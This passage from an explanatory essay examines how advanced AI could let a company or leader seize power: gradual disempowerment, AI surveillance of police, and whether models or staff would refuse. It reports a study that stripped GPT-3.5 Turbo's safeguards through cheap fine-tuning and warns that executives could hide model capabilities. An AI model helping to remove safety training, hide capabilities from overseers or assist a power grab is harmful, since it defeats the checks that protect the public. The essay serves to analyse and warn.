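*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone is plotting to seize power. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they need people to function. In the United States, for example, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers, most of whom earn their money by working, account for about 70 per cent of spending. Even states that treated people terribly depended on them, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic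 human needs. If AI did most of the work, a state could live on taxes from AI companies and would have much less reason to care what voters wanted.

Oil-rich countries provide a rough test of whether citizens keep their political power when their government doesn't need their taxes. Many, such as Saudi Arabia, raise little money from taxing their citizens and give them little say, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect. Norway, however, was a well-established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions may therefore survive when a government no longer needs its citizens' money, at least for half a century. The test is rough because Norway still needs Norwegians to work as police officers, judges and soldiers.

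On this account, a company could gain political power without seizing it, as rival firms and governments handed more decisions to its AI for fear of falling behind. Its chief executive would still need some way to make officials obey orders they disagreed with.

### What still needs people

AI models already do a good deal of office work, such as drafting documents, searching records and writing software, but they can't yet patrol a street or carry a protester out of a building. A company trying to seize and hold power would therefore probably still need human police, for example to remove a minister, long after it could replace the ministry's clerks.

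The United States has about 20 million state and local government employees, including teachers, nurses and police officers, and more than two million federal civilian staff. Most could ignore a new ruler for weeks by carrying on as usual. The ruler would need somebody to act against those who refused to cooperate, even if not everyone had to be enthusiastic. AI companies also depend on people to repair power lines and replace broken parts in data centres, so a company that antagonised the public might have trouble keeping its AI running.

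AI could still help a ruler do more with fewer people, mainly through surveillance. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 150,000 informers, in a country of 16 million. Much of their work was listening to conversations, reading letters and writing reports, which AI can increasingly do. A ruler could use AI to watch his own police and army for signs of disloyalty. Officers who had to assume he was reading their messages would find it harder to agree among themselves to disobey.

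That would help someone who already had a police force more than a company with none. The company's chief executive would still have to recruit the first few thousand armed people, or control robots that could do their job.

### Whether AI systems would refuse

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and behaviour the company wants its models to have. Anthropic wrote that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed many people to help, including soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, and that replacing them with AI might remove an important check. To help preserve this check, it wants Claude to see itself as one of those many hands and to refuse to take part, even if Anthropic asks it to.

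Human conscience rarely stops every unit, so plotters can usually find one willing to act and hide the plot from the rest. If the training worked and every copy of a model refused, they would find no willing unit among the copies.

A company can retrain its model to stop refusing much faster than a general could change his soldiers' consciences. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, working as customers without access to the weights, stripped the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Forethought notes that employees at AI companies already use "helpful-only" versions of models, which have few guardrails. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-purpose models, and the company says it trains some specialised ones that don't fully fit the document. A promise that Claude will refuse is therefore only as reliable as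 the controls on who may retrain it or run a different model.

Even a model designed to refuse to help with a power grab might not recognise one. Forethought asks what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, or when it lacks the context to judge. South Korean presidents can legally declare martial law in some circumstances, and not all the soldiers flying towards the Assembly knew why they were going. A leader could also use AI to write a persuasive legal justification for each order. Armies would be reluctant to buy machines that questioned their commanders' orders, and a model that refused too readily could cause an army to lose a war.

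### Whether a company's own staff would refuse

Until AI systems can do all the work of building AI, a chief executive who wanted a disloyal model would need help from employees, and the plan would be harder to keep secret with each additional helper. Suppose that each person who knew about the plan had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. If ten people knew, the chance that nobody would report it is about 90 per cent. With 100 people it falls to 37 per cent, and with 500 it is below 1 per cent. Real employees don't decide independently, as this calculation assumes. They take cues from their colleagues, as Singh's officers do, so one person's silence can make others think that nothing is wrong, and one resignation can lead many others to resign.

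Technology workers have sometimes refused to cooperate. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's part in the Pentagon's Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract, but by 2026 it was supplying AI for the Pentagon's classified networks.

The most powerful staff revolt at an AI company supported its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. He returned within five days, and most of the board left. Many employees had a financial reason to sign, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company staying intact.

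Nobody in that dispute asked OpenAI's staff to do anything illegal, and many would surely have refused to help with a coup. But the board, which had the legal power to restrain Altman, could not do so against the staff's wishes. Employees who trust their leader could protect him from outside checks for a long time before they realised what he was planning.

Automating AI research would weaken this check, possibly before robots could replace soldiers. Forethought warns that executives with sole access to a company's best models could hide how capable those models were. It recommends security controls that even senior executives can't override. These controls would be easier to set up while the company still had hundreds of researchers who could insist on them.
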